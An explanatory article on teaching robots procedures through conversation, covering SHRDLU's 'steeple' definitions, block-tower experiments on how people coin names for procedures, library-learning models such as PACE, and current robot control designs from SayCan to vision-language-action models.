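# Instructing robots in natural language, and whether they can learn new procedures from conversation

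## What would it mean for a robot to learn a procedure from conversation?

Natural-language instruction of robots means directing a robot in ordinary sentences, spoken or typed, rather than with program code or a joystick. Researchers have worked on it since about 1970. The simplest case is a command the robot can already carry out, such as "pick up the red block". People who work together also explain new procedures to each other. They explain a procedure once, agree on a name for it, and afterwards use only the name. A robot that could learn from its user in this way would not need a programmer every time the user wanted something new done.

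*Learning to communicate about shared procedural abstractions* (McCarthy, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021), a study of pairs of people building block towers, opens with an example from a kitchen. A new cook gets instructions one ingredient at a time, first to melt 30 grams of butter in the small pan and then to stir in 30 grams of flour. A more experienced cook needs only "make a roux" and carries out the steps as a single routine. "Make a roux" is a *procedural abstraction*, a single name for a sequence of actions. It shortens the instruction, and it also lets whoever plans the meal stop thinking about the separate steps and spares the cooks from having to settle who melts the butter and who stirs in the flour.

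A robot in the cook's place is an example of an *embodied agent*, which is a robot, or a simulated body in a virtual world, that perceives its surroundings and acts in them. Before the robot can melt the butter in the small pan, it has to connect "butter" and "small pan" to particular things on the counter, and "melt" to something it does. This link from a word to the objects, places or movements it refers to is called *grounding*.

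The link between a word and what a robot perceives can be quite mechanical. *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (Mohan, Mininger and colleagues, 2025) describes a table-top robot arm that starts with no color words. Its design predates today's language models. An overhead camera supplies the average red, green and blue values of each foam block. A classifier, trained only on the instructor's examples, divides the possible values into regions and gives each region a symbol, such as R43. A separate memory entry ties the word "red" to R43. The system doesn't reserve "red" for a color, so an instructor could teach the arm that "red" is a shape.

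The same arm has a few commands for acting: point to an object, pick up an object, put down the object at given coordinates. These are its *primitives*, the actions an agent can perform from the start and that have no smaller named actions inside them. There is still plenty going on inside "pick up", since the robot's controller has to calculate the motion of the arm, but the instructor has no words for any of it and needs none. "Pick up" is also a *skill*, a movement routine that the robot can execute on request. The two terms overlap without being the same. "Primitive" is about where an action stands in the vocabulary, "skill" about whether the robot can physically do it. In many newer robots the movement comes from a *policy*, a function, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot observes to its next action. (Some policies, known as vision-language-action models, take the instruction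 as an input along with the camera images.)

An agent's *library* is the set of primitives and procedural abstractions it can use at a given moment. Once the cook learns to make a roux, that procedure joins the library and can be used like any other entry, so a white sauce can be explained as "make a roux, then whisk in milk". McCarthy and colleagues stress that an abstraction can combine with primitives and other abstractions into larger programs. Each new abstraction therefore shortens later explanations.

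### Three things a speaker can ask for

Some requests name an action and an object the listener already knows, such as "Stir the sauce" for a cook who can stir and can see the sauce. If there are two sauces on the stove, the cook doesn't know which one is meant. This is a problem of grounding, and asking or pointing resolves it.

Other requests call for a new combination of known actions. A cook who has never heard of a roux can already melt, stir and pour, so a sentence or two can supply the missing sequence. Words are enough because the listener can connect each of them to something it already knows how to do. To learn the procedure, the listener must also remember the steps under a name instead of forgetting them once they are done.

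Some instructions call for movements the agent has never made. Suppose the chef says "toss the pancake" to a cook who has never tossed one. Explaining "flick your wrist as the pan comes up" is accurate but doesn't help much, because no sequence of movements the cook already knows produces a toss. The cook has to watch and practice. A robot in the same position needs a new or better policy, which a definition in words does not provide.

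Which of these a speaker is asking for depends on the listener's library, so the wording alone does not show it. "Slice the onion" is a known action for a cook but a new movement for a robot that has only picked up and put down foam blocks. The speaker often has no way of knowing which it will be.

### SHRDLU and the steeple

SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, already showed most of what makes the problem interesting. He described it in a thesis in 1971 and a book in 1972. A person typed English sentences, and a screen showed a robot hand moving toy blocks and pyramids on a table. There was no physical arm or working camera. The program's database held the size, shape, color and location of every object from the start, so a word had to connect only to a database entry. Winograd (1971) reports in *Procedures as a Representation for Data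 in a Computer Program* that SHRDLU had a vocabulary of about 200 words and took 5 to 20 seconds to process each sentence.

Late in the sample dialogue, the user starts a question with "does a steeple", and the program interrupts with a message that it does not know the word. The user defines a "steeple" as "a stack which contains two green cubes and a pyramid", and the program accepts the definition. The user asks whether there are any steeples now, and the program answers no. The user then types "build one", and the hand clears off a large green cube and stacks the two green cubes and a tall red pyramid.

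To store the definition, the program turned the phrase after "is" into an internal description of an object, as it did with any noun phrase, and saved it. It then made a dictionary entry for a new noun, whose meaning was a very short program that inserted the saved description. Winograd gives a second example, "marb", for a red block which is behind a box. If the user then mentions "two big marbs", the program builds the same description as it would for two big red blocks behind a box. The quotation marks around the word signaled that a definition was coming. The program could just as easily have treated every unfamiliar word as a new one, but then it would no longer have caught typing errors immediately.

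The user had added a word in conversation that the program could act on, but the program had not quite learned a procedure, because the user said what a steeple is and never said how to build one. Winograd (1974), in *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, comments beside the same dialogue that the description was enough for the program to recognize steeples and to deduce a plan for building new ones. The program deduced the plan using routines it already had before the conversation began.

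*A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (Winograd, 1973) shows what those routines looked like. When the command is to grasp a block B1 while the hand is holding another block, B2, the routine GRASP checks that the hand can move B1, then whether the hand is already holding B1, then whether it is holding something else. Since it is holding B2, GRASP calls GET-RID-OF, which calls PUTON. PUTON looks for an empty place on the table and calls PUT, which works out where the hand must go and calls MOVEHAND. GRASP is a procedural abstraction in the same sense as the roux, with further abstractions nested inside it and something close to a primitive at the bottom, but a programmer wrote all of it.

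In conversation, users could teach Winograd's program nouns like "steeple", names for single objects (the biggest block became "superblock") and simple facts about what they liked, but they could not change its routines. Winograd imagined a version of the program whose pick-up routine failed whenever something was sitting on the block, and said he would like to be able to tell it in English to take everything off the block first. He thought the program would need a model of its own behavior to do this, so that it could treat its routines as data to modify. He left this for future work.

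SHRDLU could not learn every noun the way it learned "steeple". The definition had to use words and concepts the program already had, and "face", as in the face of a block, can't be defined that way. A face is part of an object without being an object itself, and that idea would have affected the program's whole model of its world. Winograd called it "a bit deceptive" for a program to accept new words so easily, and he considered the need to program most of SHRDLU's knowledge one of its main limits.

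A What-level instruction names a task, and a How-level instruction specifies how to carry it out. Once SHRDLU had a definition of a steeple, it could take "build one" as a What-level instruction and work out the steps itself. This was an advantage over a memorized list of moves. The cube it needed had things on top of it, which the definition did not mention, and the program dealt with them anyway. A fixed sequence of "pick up, put down" would have got stuck. However, the user could only get results that Winograd's routines were able to plan. If the routines could not reach a result, describing it more carefully would not have helped, and the user had no way to supply the missing steps.

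Mohan and colleagues' robot arm comes much closer to learning a procedure from conversation. It learns verbs as sequences of primitive actions, so "move" can come to mean picking an object up and putting it down. When the instructor tells it to "store" an object and it doesn't know the verb, it asks a series of questions. In the published example, it has to learn the words "orange" and "in", then a description of the goal, and then the actions that achieve it.

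### Five tests

A robot that does what it has just heard may have learned a procedure, or it may have combined a few words with a great deal of earlier programming. Five tests help to tell the cases apart:

1. A person taught the procedure in words, during the interaction.
2. It works with new objects or numbers.
3. It can serve inside later definitions.
4. It is still there later.
5. Both partners can tell what it will do.

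They are separate tests, and a system can pass some and fail others. The steeple does.

It does well on the test of teaching in words, though the words described a thing and the procedure came from elsewhere. This test excludes cases where the robot gains the new ability some other way, as when an engineer writes a `make_roux` function overnight or retrains the robot's policy on recordings. Such a robot might make an excellent roux and pass every other test on the list, but it would not have learned to make the roux from conversation.

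A cook who can make a roux only with 30 grams of butter has memorized a single case. SHRDLU was more flexible about objects, but not about numbers or colors. Its saved definition of "steeple" didn't specify which pyramid to use, so the program picked one. The definition did fix the number of cubes at two and their color as green, so a steeple of three blue cubes would need a separate definition.

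The published dialogue never uses "steeple" to define a second word, but the design allows it. The new entry is an ordinary noun, and the "marb" example shows such a noun working inside a longer phrase, which is all that a further definition would require. This matters because if taught procedures cannot contain other taught procedures, every explanation has to be given entirely in primitives, and earlier lessons do not shorten later ones.

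The dialogue does not show whether the system will remember "steeple", because the user uses the word only two sentences after defining it. The interesting question about a cook is whether they still understand "make a roux" on the next shift. A machine can easily forget. If the text of the conversation is its only record of a definition, it may handle the new word perfectly until the conversation ends and have no record of it the next day.

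The steeple does worst on predictability. SHRDLU could explain its actions well afterwards because it kept a record of which goal had called which, so the user could ask why it had cleared off a cube and get a correct answer. It was much less able to say beforehand what it could do. When the user asked whether a pyramid could support a pyramid, the program answered that it did not know, since it had no way to examine its own routines. When the user then told it to stack up two pyramids, it tried and failed.

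The user also did not know what building a steeple would involve. Asking "are there any steeples now?" was a sensible and easy way to check the definition, but the answer could not show how the program would build one. To build the steeple, the program cleared a green cube, removing without warning a red cube and a small pyramid that the user had earlier told it to put there.

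## How do people come to share words for procedures as they work together?

When two people keep referring to the same thing, they soon shorten what they call it. Psychologists have studied this since the 1960s, usually by asking one person to describe an unfamiliar picture so that another can pick it out of a set. The phrase a pair settles on as they interact is called a *convention*, and outsiders may not understand it.

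Agreeing on a word is harder for a procedure than for a picture, because a picture is a single thing before anyone names it, while people can divide a sequence of actions in many places. Two cooks who both say "roux" also need to agree on whether the roux is done when the flour goes in or only after it has cooked for a minute. Partners therefore have to agree on which actions a word covers as well as on the word itself, and they usually do this while they work.

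### Forty-nine pairs and three towers

McCarthy and colleagues studied this by pairing up 98 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. One member of each pair, the Architect, saw a picture of two towers side by side, each made of four domino-shaped blocks, two upright and two lying flat. The other, the Builder, saw an empty grid and had to rebuild the picture from the Architect's typed messages of at most 100 characters each. After each message, the Builder placed some blocks while the Architect watched them appear. The Builder could not write back or move a block once it was down. After the eighth block, both saw how far the result was from the target.

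Each scene combined two of three different towers, so only three scenes were possible. Each scene appeared once in each of four rounds, for a total of twelve trials, so every Architect had to communicate each tower eight times. Each tower appeared equally often on the left and on the right.

The pairs were good at this from the start. McCarthy and colleagues scored each attempt from 0 to 1, deducting for missing parts of the target and for blocks outside it. The average score rose from 0.876 in the first round, which is about one block out of place, to 0.98 in the last, according to *Cognitive Consequences of Physical Assembly* (McCarthy, 2024), a dissertation that analyzes the same 49 pairs more fully. The starting score was high partly because of selection. The researchers recruited 73 pairs and excluded 24 under rules fixed in advance, because the pair scored too low on too many trials,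 or because someone reported being confused by the task or not being fluent in English. The excluded third probably includes some pairs who never managed to understand each other.

Architects also wrote less. In the fitted trend, they used 10.8 fewer words per trial with each round, and sent about two fewer messages per trial by the last round than in the first. Part of this could have come from people dropping words like "okay" and "the" as they got used to the job. To check, two annotators who didn't know where each message came from picked out only the phrases that referred to something in the scene. These phrases also changed, with "block" and "horizontal" becoming rarer and "shape" and "C" more common. For one tower, an early message had "two blocks placed horizontally side by side", and by the fourth round the instruction was "upside down U one spot from left".

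In McCarthy's later count, references to single blocks fell from about 7.3 per trial to 3.6, and references to whole towers rose from about 0.6 to 1.1. Each scene has eight blocks and two towers, so an Architect who had switched completely would refer to no single blocks and two towers. The average Architect got about halfway. Some pairs had presumably switched completely while others were still listing blocks, and twelve trials may be too few for everyone to switch.

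Every pair saw the same three towers throughout, and no comparison group got new towers each time, so it is unclear how much of the reduction in words came from general practice at giving instructions. The change in vocabulary is harder to explain by practice, since someone who only got better at describing blocks would have no reason to start talking about a C.

Different pairs used less similar words as they moved from describing blocks to describing towers. McCarthy and colleagues compared the pairs' word frequencies using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of frequencies are identical. The average divergence between pairs grew by 0.080 from the first round to the last (95% confidence interval 0.041 to 0.118). Most people describe a single block in much the same way, but there are several reasonable names for a tower, and each pair needs only one that works for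 them. A robot's dictionary collected from one group of users will therefore lack many of the words that the next user comes up with.

### The name comes after the steps

A newer experiment from the same research group shows more clearly how names come into use. In *Gesturing Toward Abstraction*, Maeda, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 20 pairs do the task with real LEGO blocks instead of on a screen. The partners sat in separate rooms wearing augmented-reality headsets. The Architect recorded spoken instructions and hand movements, and the Builder played them back with a pair of virtual hands laid over the real table. There were three towers of three blocks each. Two looked like the letters C and L, and the third was a three-dimensional shape chosen because it had no obvious name. Each tower appeared once per round, always in a new position and orientation. The share of correct builds rose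 from 74.03% in the first round to 98.36% in the fourth.

In the first round, Architects started with the individual blocks and introduced a word for the whole tower near the end. In later rounds, they used the word early. In the typed messages from the online study, one Architect also named the shape last, finishing a series of block instructions with "on top. to form a long looking C".

Naming a shape after describing how to build it carries almost no risk, because the blocks are already in place, or nearly so, when the Builder hears "C". A Builder who would never have thought of the shape as a C can look at it and see what the Architect means, just as a learner can when a chef says "and that's a roux" over a finished pan. The Architect uses a few extra words once, and can then try the name alone the next time.

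Pairs differed in their choice of words here too. Some called the C an "alligator" or a "crocodile". For the third tower, Architects said "T" 36 times, "cross" 21 times and "tree", the researchers' own label, only 4 times. According to Maeda and colleagues, "T" and "cross" also reflect different ways of grouping the same three blocks.

A tower's name covered what stayed the same from one trial to the next, and the Architect still had to supply whatever had changed. In "Upside down U one spot from left", for example, a fixed name is followed by a position that varies. Architects in the LEGO study seldom gave a position when they first introduced a tower's name, but by the last round they often gave it both in speech and with a gesture.

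People also differed in how much they relied on gestures. When saying where a single block should go, 8 of the 20 Architects drifted toward short, vague phrases such as "here" plus a gesture, so a transcript of their instructions would be almost useless by the end. Another 4 came to rely on speech alone.

"C", like SHRDLU's "steeple", may name only a shape and not a procedure. A Builder who knows the alphabet can work out the steps from the shape alone, and nothing in the typed study rules this out. The LEGO study has some evidence that the word came to stand for a routine as well. In the first round, 19 of the 20 Builders put the blocks on the grid one at a time. In the last round, 11 of them assembled the whole tower before setting it down. The change may partly reflect greater skill with the blocks, but it is much like the way an experienced cook makes a roux without stopping between steps.

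Neither experiment tested whether words such as "alligator" lasted beyond the session, which took 30 to 50 minutes online and about an hour with LEGO.

### When a new unit pays for itself

McCarthy and colleagues also wrote a computer model of the two players to explain two features of the results. People mostly named whole towers rather than half-towers or entire scenes. They also made the effort to introduce names even though block-by-block instructions were already working well.

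In the model, each player represents a scene as a program in a *domain-specific language* (DSL), a small programming language whose operations match the concepts of one task. This one has commands for placing a horizontal block (`h`), placing a vertical block (`v`), and moving the hand left or right, along with the digits 1 to 9. These form the player's starting library and are enough to describe any tower.

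After each trial, the model looks for stretches of program that it could turn into a single new command. This is *library learning*, a technique the researchers took from DreamCoder, a system that builds up its own library of commands as it solves problems. The difficulty is deciding which stretches deserve a command. The model rates a possible library $\mathcal{L}$ by the formula

$$P(\mathcal{L} \mid T_1, \dots, T_N) \;\propto\; e^{-w \cdot \text{size}(\mathcal{L})} \times \prod_{n=1}^{N} e^{-\text{MDL}(T_n \mid \mathcal{L})}$$

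Here $T_1$ to $T_N$ are the scenes so far, and size is the number of commands in the library. MDL stands for minimum description length, the length of the shortest program that produces a scene using that library. Taking logarithms makes the formula easier to read. The best library is the one with the lowest total cost, where

$$\text{cost} = w \cdot \text{size}(\mathcal{L}) + \sum_{n=1}^{N} \text{MDL}(T_n \mid \mathcal{L})$$

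Adding a command raises the first term by $w$ and lowers the second by the amount it shortens the programs for the scenes so far. A new command is therefore worth adding once it shortens those programs by more than $w$ in total.

Suppose a tower takes seven commands to write out, and one command once it has a name. The name saves six commands each time the tower appears. McCarthy and colleagues tried penalties of 1.5, 3.2 and 9.6. At $w = 3.2$ the name pays for itself after a single use, since 6 is more than 3.2. At $w = 9.6$ one use isn't enough but two are, because they save 12. A command for only part of a tower, saving two commands each time, has a harder time of it:

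| Saving per use | $w = 1.5$ | $w = 3.2$ | $w = 9.6$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six commands (a whole tower) | 1 use | 1 use | 2 uses |
| Two commands (part of a tower) | 1 use | 2 uses | 5 uses |

Without a penalty, the best library would list every scene so far, each with its own command, and a very large penalty would stop the model from ever adding anything.

When McCarthy and colleagues ran the model on the trial sequences their participants had seen, it found whole-tower commands across a wide range of penalties, though noticeably later at $w = 9.6$. To their surprise, it always found commands for parts of towers first, often for the two blocks at the lower left of both the L and the C. These partial commands delay the whole-tower ones by leaving less to save. If a partial command has already cut the seven-command tower to five, naming the whole tower saves only four more commands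 per use, and at $w = 9.6$ it now takes three uses to outweigh the penalty.

People hardly ever mentioned parts of towers. McCarthy and colleagues could not tell whether participants failed to notice these parts or noticed them but didn't think them worth mentioning. If participants did notice them, the model could be right about what people see and wrong only about what they choose to say. Naming a whole scene gains little when two tower names and a position already describe it.

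### Being understood against being brief

Once a command is in the library, the partner still has to learn a word for it. In the model, the words for the basic commands are fixed, so both players know what "place a horizontal block" means. New commands get their names from a small set of made-up words, such as "chunkA" and "chunkB", and at first the Architect considers every matching of words to commands equally likely. The Architect updates these beliefs after each trial based on what the Builder did. For example, if the Builder made an L in response to "chunkA", the Architect infers that "chunkA" probably means L.

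The Architect must then choose between a long program in familiar words and a short one in newer words. The model scores each combination of a program $T$ and the words $u$ for it as

$$U = (1-\beta)\sum_i \ln P_L(t_i \mid u) \;-\; \beta\,|T|$$

The first part measures how likely the Builder is to interpret each step $t_i$ as the Architect intended. It is zero if the Builder is certain to understand and negative otherwise. The second part penalizes length, where $|T|$ is the number of steps. The number $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets how much brevity counts.

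Suppose the Builder is certain to understand the seven commands for the tower but has only an even chance of understanding its name. At $\beta = 0$ length doesn't matter, so the long version scores 0 and the name about −0.69, and the Architect keeps using the block commands. At $\beta = 0.1$ the scores are nearly equal, at −0.70 for the long version and −0.72 for the name. At $\beta = 0.3$ the long version scores −2.1 and the name about −0.79, so the name is clearly the better choice.

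In the simulations, Architects with $\beta$ above 0.5 always used the shortest program they had. By the third round they had dropped nearly all their block instructions, and they caused more building errors. At $\beta = 0$, Architects kept listing blocks even after their libraries contained whole towers. At $\beta = 0.3$, they gradually used fewer block instructions, which came closest to what people did.

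McCarthy also ran the model with only one of its two kinds of learning at a time. When the players could not add commands to their libraries, instructions never got shorter, because the players had no shorter commands to use. When they could add commands but not update their beliefs about words, accuracy did not improve. This is a reasonable argument that the model needs both kinds of learning, but weaker evidence that people work this way. McCarthy says other models built on the same two ideas could make similar predictions.

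The worked example suggests a difference between the model and the participants. At $\beta = 0.3$, the simulated Architect uses a name with only a 50% chance of being understood if it saves six commands. Human Architects could more safely give the blocks and the name in the same message, but the model has to choose between them. The model's made-up words are also harder to understand than the real ones, since "chunkA" gives no hint of its meaning, while "upside down U" is fairly clear the first time anyone hears it. McCarthy and colleagues planned to collect data on which names people expect for each tower, so that the model could start with better than random guesses. They also noted that the model could not refer back to earlier trials. People did this often ("the same C again"), frequently at about the time they began naming whole towers.

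The model's most important simplification is that it computes one library after each trial and gives it to both players, so the Architect and the Builder learn each new unit at the same moment and the Builder lacks only the word for it. The assumption is defensible for this experiment, because both people had been looking at the same towers. But it excludes cases where one partner has a procedure and the other has never put those steps together, as with an expert and a novice, or a user and a robot. McCarthy makes the same point about experts and novices in the dissertation, and adds that a player in that situation would have to reason about which concepts the partner has, as well as which words.

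### Two machines that have to learn the words

In *Towards Learning Abstractions via Reinforcement Learning*, Jergéus, Karlsson Oinonen and colleagues (2022) made a first attempt to have the Architect learn by trial and error. They trained a neural network as the Architect, rewarding it for completing shapes and giving it larger rewards for using fewer messages. From time to time, the network could add a new message that stood for a common sequence of existing ones. It needed over 350,000 rounds of training to learn all the shapes with only the original messages, 160,000 when it could invent new ones, and 17,500 when the researchers supplied the right ones at the outset. So a good vocabulary makes the task much easier for the speaker to learn. But the simulated Builder understood every new message perfectly from its first use, so the Architect never risked being misunderstood, which is the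 main reason to be careful with a new word.

Thomas, Silvi and colleagues (2024) removed this assumption in *PACE* (Procedural Abstractions for Communicating Efficiently), where both the architect and the builder are computer programs. They begin with no agreed signals, even for single blocks. The builder is a neural network that has to learn from experience what each signal means, including the signal for a new unit that the architect has only just added to its library. There are 31 shapes, most of them resembling letters, and each scene shows two side by side. The agents train on 930 scenes and are tested on another 31, which pair the shapes in ways that never occurred in training.

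PACE cycles through three phases.

In the *selection* phase, the architect picks a program for each scene. At first there is only one, a list of horizontal and vertical blocks. Later there may be several of different lengths. The architect keeps a running score $Q(a)$ for every instruction $a$, which reflects how reliably the builder has carried it out, and calculates the value of a program $p$ as

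$$Q(p) = \prod_{i=1}^{|p|} \gamma\, Q(a_i), \qquad \gamma = 0.99$$

Each instruction multiplies a program's value by 0.99, so longer programs have slightly lower values, and a single unreliable instruction lowers the value much more. The architect chooses the program with the highest value 90% of the time and otherwise picks one at random.

In the *communication* phase, the architect's network turns each instruction into one of 30 possible signals. The builder's network receives the signal and the current grid and predicts what the grid should look like next. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the builder's errors. The score of the instruction also moves halfway toward 1 if the builder got it right, and halfway toward 0 if not. (The agents don't have to communicate positions, which the researchers attach to each instruction separately.)

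The *abstraction* phase comes after 40 passes through the training scenes. The architect searches its preferred programs for the sequence that would shorten them most if it became a single instruction. This search uses the same description-length idea as McCarthy and colleagues' model, but without the penalty $w$. The architect adds the new instruction to the library with a score of 0, then uses it to add shorter versions of its programs, and the cycle starts again.

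The formula for $Q(p)$ shows how reliable a new instruction must be before the architect prefers it. Suppose the instruction replaces eight primitives that the builder always gets right, each with a score of 1. Together the primitives have a value of $0.99^8$, about 0.923, while the new instruction has a value of $0.99 \times Q$. The architect therefore prefers the new instruction when $Q$ is greater than $0.99^7$, or about 0.93. Four successes in a row raise the score from 0 through 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 to 0.9375, just above that threshold, but a mistake after that halves it.

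An instruction that replaces fewer primitives has to be more reliable. One that replaces only two needs a score above 0.99, which takes seven straight successes to reach from 0. PACE is much more cautious than McCarthy and colleagues' simulated Architect at $\beta = 0.3$, since it won't routinely use a name that fails even one time in ten.

Over about 20 cycles, the average program shrank from 9.95 instructions to 4.92 (plus or minus 0.20), averaged over 16 runs. The builder's accuracy dipped each time a new instruction appeared and then recovered.

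Thomas and colleagues compared this with a variant that always chose the shortest program available. Its programs became even shorter, but its accuracy dropped sharply with every new instruction. At first it recovered each time, but eventually it got steadily worse, as new instructions arrived before the builder had learned the old ones. The simulated architects with a high $\beta$ had a milder version of this problem. Giving each new instruction a starting score of 1 instead of 0 also lowered performance in a test with one common shape, because the architect used the instruction heavily before the builder knew what it meant.

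### Why some shapes never get a name

PACE keeps only some of the instructions it tries. It kept one for two vertical blocks stacked on top of each other, which Thomas and colleagues call a "tower", but dropped one for an H lying on its side. The two-block tower was more than 20 times as common in the training scenes as the H.

The name for the H drops out of use because it gets too little practice, even though the H is the bigger shape and naming it shortens a program by more each time. Until a new instruction passes its threshold, the architect uses it only when picking a program at random, and only in scenes that contain the shape. The stacked pair gets over 20 times as many of these chances as the H. The builder's network also sees far fewer examples of the H to learn the signal from. The score stays low, and the architect keeps preferring the longer programs.

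Thomas and colleagues then tested this more systematically by offering the agents candidate instructions of different sizes and frequencies at each stage and training them to see which they adopted. When the library held only the two primitives, the agents adopted nearly all the candidates. As the library grew they adopted fewer, and in the end none. *Efficiency, learnability, and structure in recursive systems of communication* (Silvi, 2026) describes this as a law of diminishing returns. The agents adopt the names that shorten instructions most early on, and the remaining candidates are too rare to shorten them much or to give the builder enough chances to learn them. In McCarthy and colleagues' model, the researchers set the limit on vocabulary by choosing $w$. In PACE, the limit comes from what the builder manages to learn. This is a more satisfying explanation, and it fits with cooks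 having a word for a roux but not for every sauce they made once.

PACE still differs from people in several ways. About a fifth of the instructions in its final programs stand for parts of shapes, which people seldom mentioned. It also needs far more practice than people do. It goes through 930 scenes 40 times in each of 20 cycles, for a total of about 740,000 scene descriptions, while the human pairs had twelve. Some of that practice went into learning signals for single blocks, which people already have words for, but this can't account for most of the gap. People also couldn't take part in this kind of training, because it sends the builder's errors back through the builder's network and into the architect's, and adjusts both together.

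No machine learns from a human speaker in either study. Both partners in the tower experiment were people, and the model of that experiment simulates them both. Both partners in PACE are programs, and their signals would mean nothing to a person. Silvi leaves open whether language models that work repeatedly with people come to use procedural abstractions as people do.

PACE's architect also can't explain a new instruction. It starts sending a new signal, and the builder has to work out the meaning from its own mistakes. A person can define a new word using words the listener already knows, as SHRDLU's user did with "steeple", and as users of the later block-building program Voxelurn do when they teach it a command. A listener that can use such a definition could learn the name for a sideways H after hearing it once, even if the shape rarely comes up.

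## How does an instruction become movement in today's robots?

A robot can use a definition in words only if it can turn those words into movement. In SHRDLU, Winograd's hand-written routines did this. Today neural networks do most of it, and engineers connect them to robots in four main ways. To see how these differ, suppose someone tells a robot, "Put the mug in the dishwasher, unless there's still coffee in it." The dishwasher is open, and the robot is across the kitchen.

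### A planner with a list of skills

In the first design, a language model is the *planner*. It receives the request as text and outputs calls to skills from a fixed list, such as "find a mug" or "pick up the mug". Each skill has its own controller or policy, which receives camera images and moves the motors.

A planner that works only from text can easily suggest sensible steps that the robot can't take right now. Ahn and colleagues at Google dealt with this in 2022 in a system named SayCan, which gives every skill on the list a score:

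$$\text{score} = P(\text{skill} \mid \text{request, steps so far}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{skill, current scene})$$

The first factor is the probability that the language model assigns to the skill's description as the next step. The second is an estimate of how likely the skill is to succeed from where the robot is now, usually made by a separate network that receives the camera image. The robot carries out the highest-scoring skill, SayCan adds it to the steps so far, and the scoring repeats until the highest-scoring option is "done".

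With invented numbers, the first round for the mug might look like this:

| Skill | Fits the request | Would succeed now | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pick up the mug | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Find a mug | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Go to the dishwasher | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

SayCan chooses each skill by multiplying a language model's estimate of how useful the skill would be by an estimate of how likely the robot is to succeed at it in its current situation. With the first estimate alone, the robot would try to pick up a mug from across the room, but with both it finds the mug first. In a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a workable sequence of skills for 84% of 101 requests, and the robot completed 74% of the requests.

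The coffee affects neither factor. The language model receives no image, and the success estimate reflects whether the robot can pick up the mug, which it can do just as well when the mug is full.

Code as Policies, which Liang and colleagues published the same year, has the language model write a short program instead of choosing one skill at a time. A program can contain a condition:

```
mug = find("mug")
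if not contains(mug, "coffee"):
    put_in(mug, "dishwasher")
```

If the program calls a function that doesn't exist, Code as Policies prompts the language model again to write it. The model can write `put_in` by combining picking up and putting down, but it can't write a working `contains` unless the robot can already detect liquid in a mug.

Newer planners receive images as well as text, so they can check the mug themselves. *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* (Byrne and Xia, 2025) describes a Google planner of this kind, which can call user-defined functions or hand a step to a vision-language-action model.

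### One network from camera to motor

A vision-language-action model (VLA) generates movements itself rather than choosing from a list of skills. At each step it receives the camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and gripper, and the instruction. It outputs a *chunk*, a short run of movements for the robot to carry out before the next set of images. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues) writes this as a probability distribution $p(A_t \mid o_t)$, where $o_t$ is everything the model receives at time $t$ and $A_t$ is the next $H$ movements.

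Two well-known models that control robots are π0.5, from the American company Physical Intelligence, and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7. Both have a *backbone*, a network already trained on large amounts of text and images, and an *action generator*, which turns the backbone's internal representation of the scene and the instruction into numbers for the motors.

The action generator in π0, the predecessor of π0.5, starts from a chunk of random numbers and corrects it in ten small steps:

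$$A \leftarrow A + 0.1 \, v(A, o)$$

Here $v$ is the network's estimate of the direction in which the chunk should change. To train it, engineers mix recorded movements with random noise and adjust the network until it can estimate the direction back to the recording. This method, called *flow matching*, is useful because there is often more than one good movement. If a glass stands in front of the mug, the gripper can go around it on the left or on the right. A network trained to give one best answer may average the two and hit the glass. With flow matching, the gripper can go around either side, depending on the random noise the network starts from. A chunk in π0 has 50 movements, which last about one second on a robot that takes 50 commands per second.

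The VLA learns to load a dishwasher from recordings. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of challenge tasks says that somebody operates the robot remotely, doing the task "hundreds of times", and engineers then train a model on the recordings. Physical Intelligence used cameras and more demonstrations to accomplish tasks he had expected to require a sense of touch, such as inserting a key or spreading peanut butter.

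A VLA with enough of these recordings could put the mug in the dishwasher, but it is less likely to follow the part about the coffee. According to Shi and colleagues, VLAs on their own typically handle only simple commands such as "put the cup on the plate". The words "unless there's still coffee in it" might have no effect, and a VLA may even do what is usually done in such a scene instead of what the person said.

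### A slow model that instructs a fast one

Hi Robot, which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2025, puts a second model in front of the VLA. This upper model is a vision-language model that takes the camera images and the full request and outputs one short text command, such as "pick up the mug". The lower model, π0, receives that command instead of the original request and generates the movements. If the request is to pick up the mug unless there is coffee in it, and there is, the upper model should give a different command, so the lower model doesn't have to interpret the condition.

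π0 produces chunks continuously, while the upper model produces a new command once a second, or immediately if the user speaks. Shi and colleagues considered having the system detect when a command was complete, but found that a one-second timer worked well. The timer also lets users correct the robot mid-task. The upper model can include a spoken reply in its output, which the system plays through a loudspeaker and removes before passing the command to π0.

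The upper model must be trained on examples of people making complicated requests, but recordings of robots don't contain any. To create some, Shi and colleagues cut the recordings into skills of one to three seconds and labeled each one, for example "pick up the lettuce". They gave another vision-language model the images and the label, and had it invent something a user might have said just before, such as "Can you add some lettuce for me?" The upper model learned to produce the label from the invented request.

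This keeps its commands close to what the lower model can do, because every label describes something a robot did. It also limits what a user can add. A request can put the skills in a new order, but if the upper model outputs a command unlike any in the recordings, π0 may do something else.

Google DeepMind divides the work the same way. In its Gemini Robotics 2 family, released in July 2026, one model makes detailed plans and another converts images and language into motor control (Google DeepMind, *Gemini Robotics 2*).

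### A general language model at the controls

The fourth design uses a general-purpose model with no robot training. One example is RoboDawn, from *Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control* by Guo, Mo and colleagues (2026). In each round, the model receives the request, camera images with position markings, the gripper's measured position, the effect of its previous commands and its own notes. It outputs a few commands from a very small set: move the gripper along an axis, rotate it, open or close it, point it in a standard direction, return home, wait, or finish. No command can move the gripper more than 20 centimeters or turn it more than 90 degrees. Ordinary motion-planning software converts each command into joint movements, and the next round begins after the arm comes to rest.

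For the mug, the model might first compare two camera views and find no coffee. It could then move the gripper 12 centimeters forward and 5 down, see from the next image that the gripper is slightly too far left, correct this, and close it. The primitives here are much smaller than "pick up the mug", so the model has to build even the simplest skill from them.

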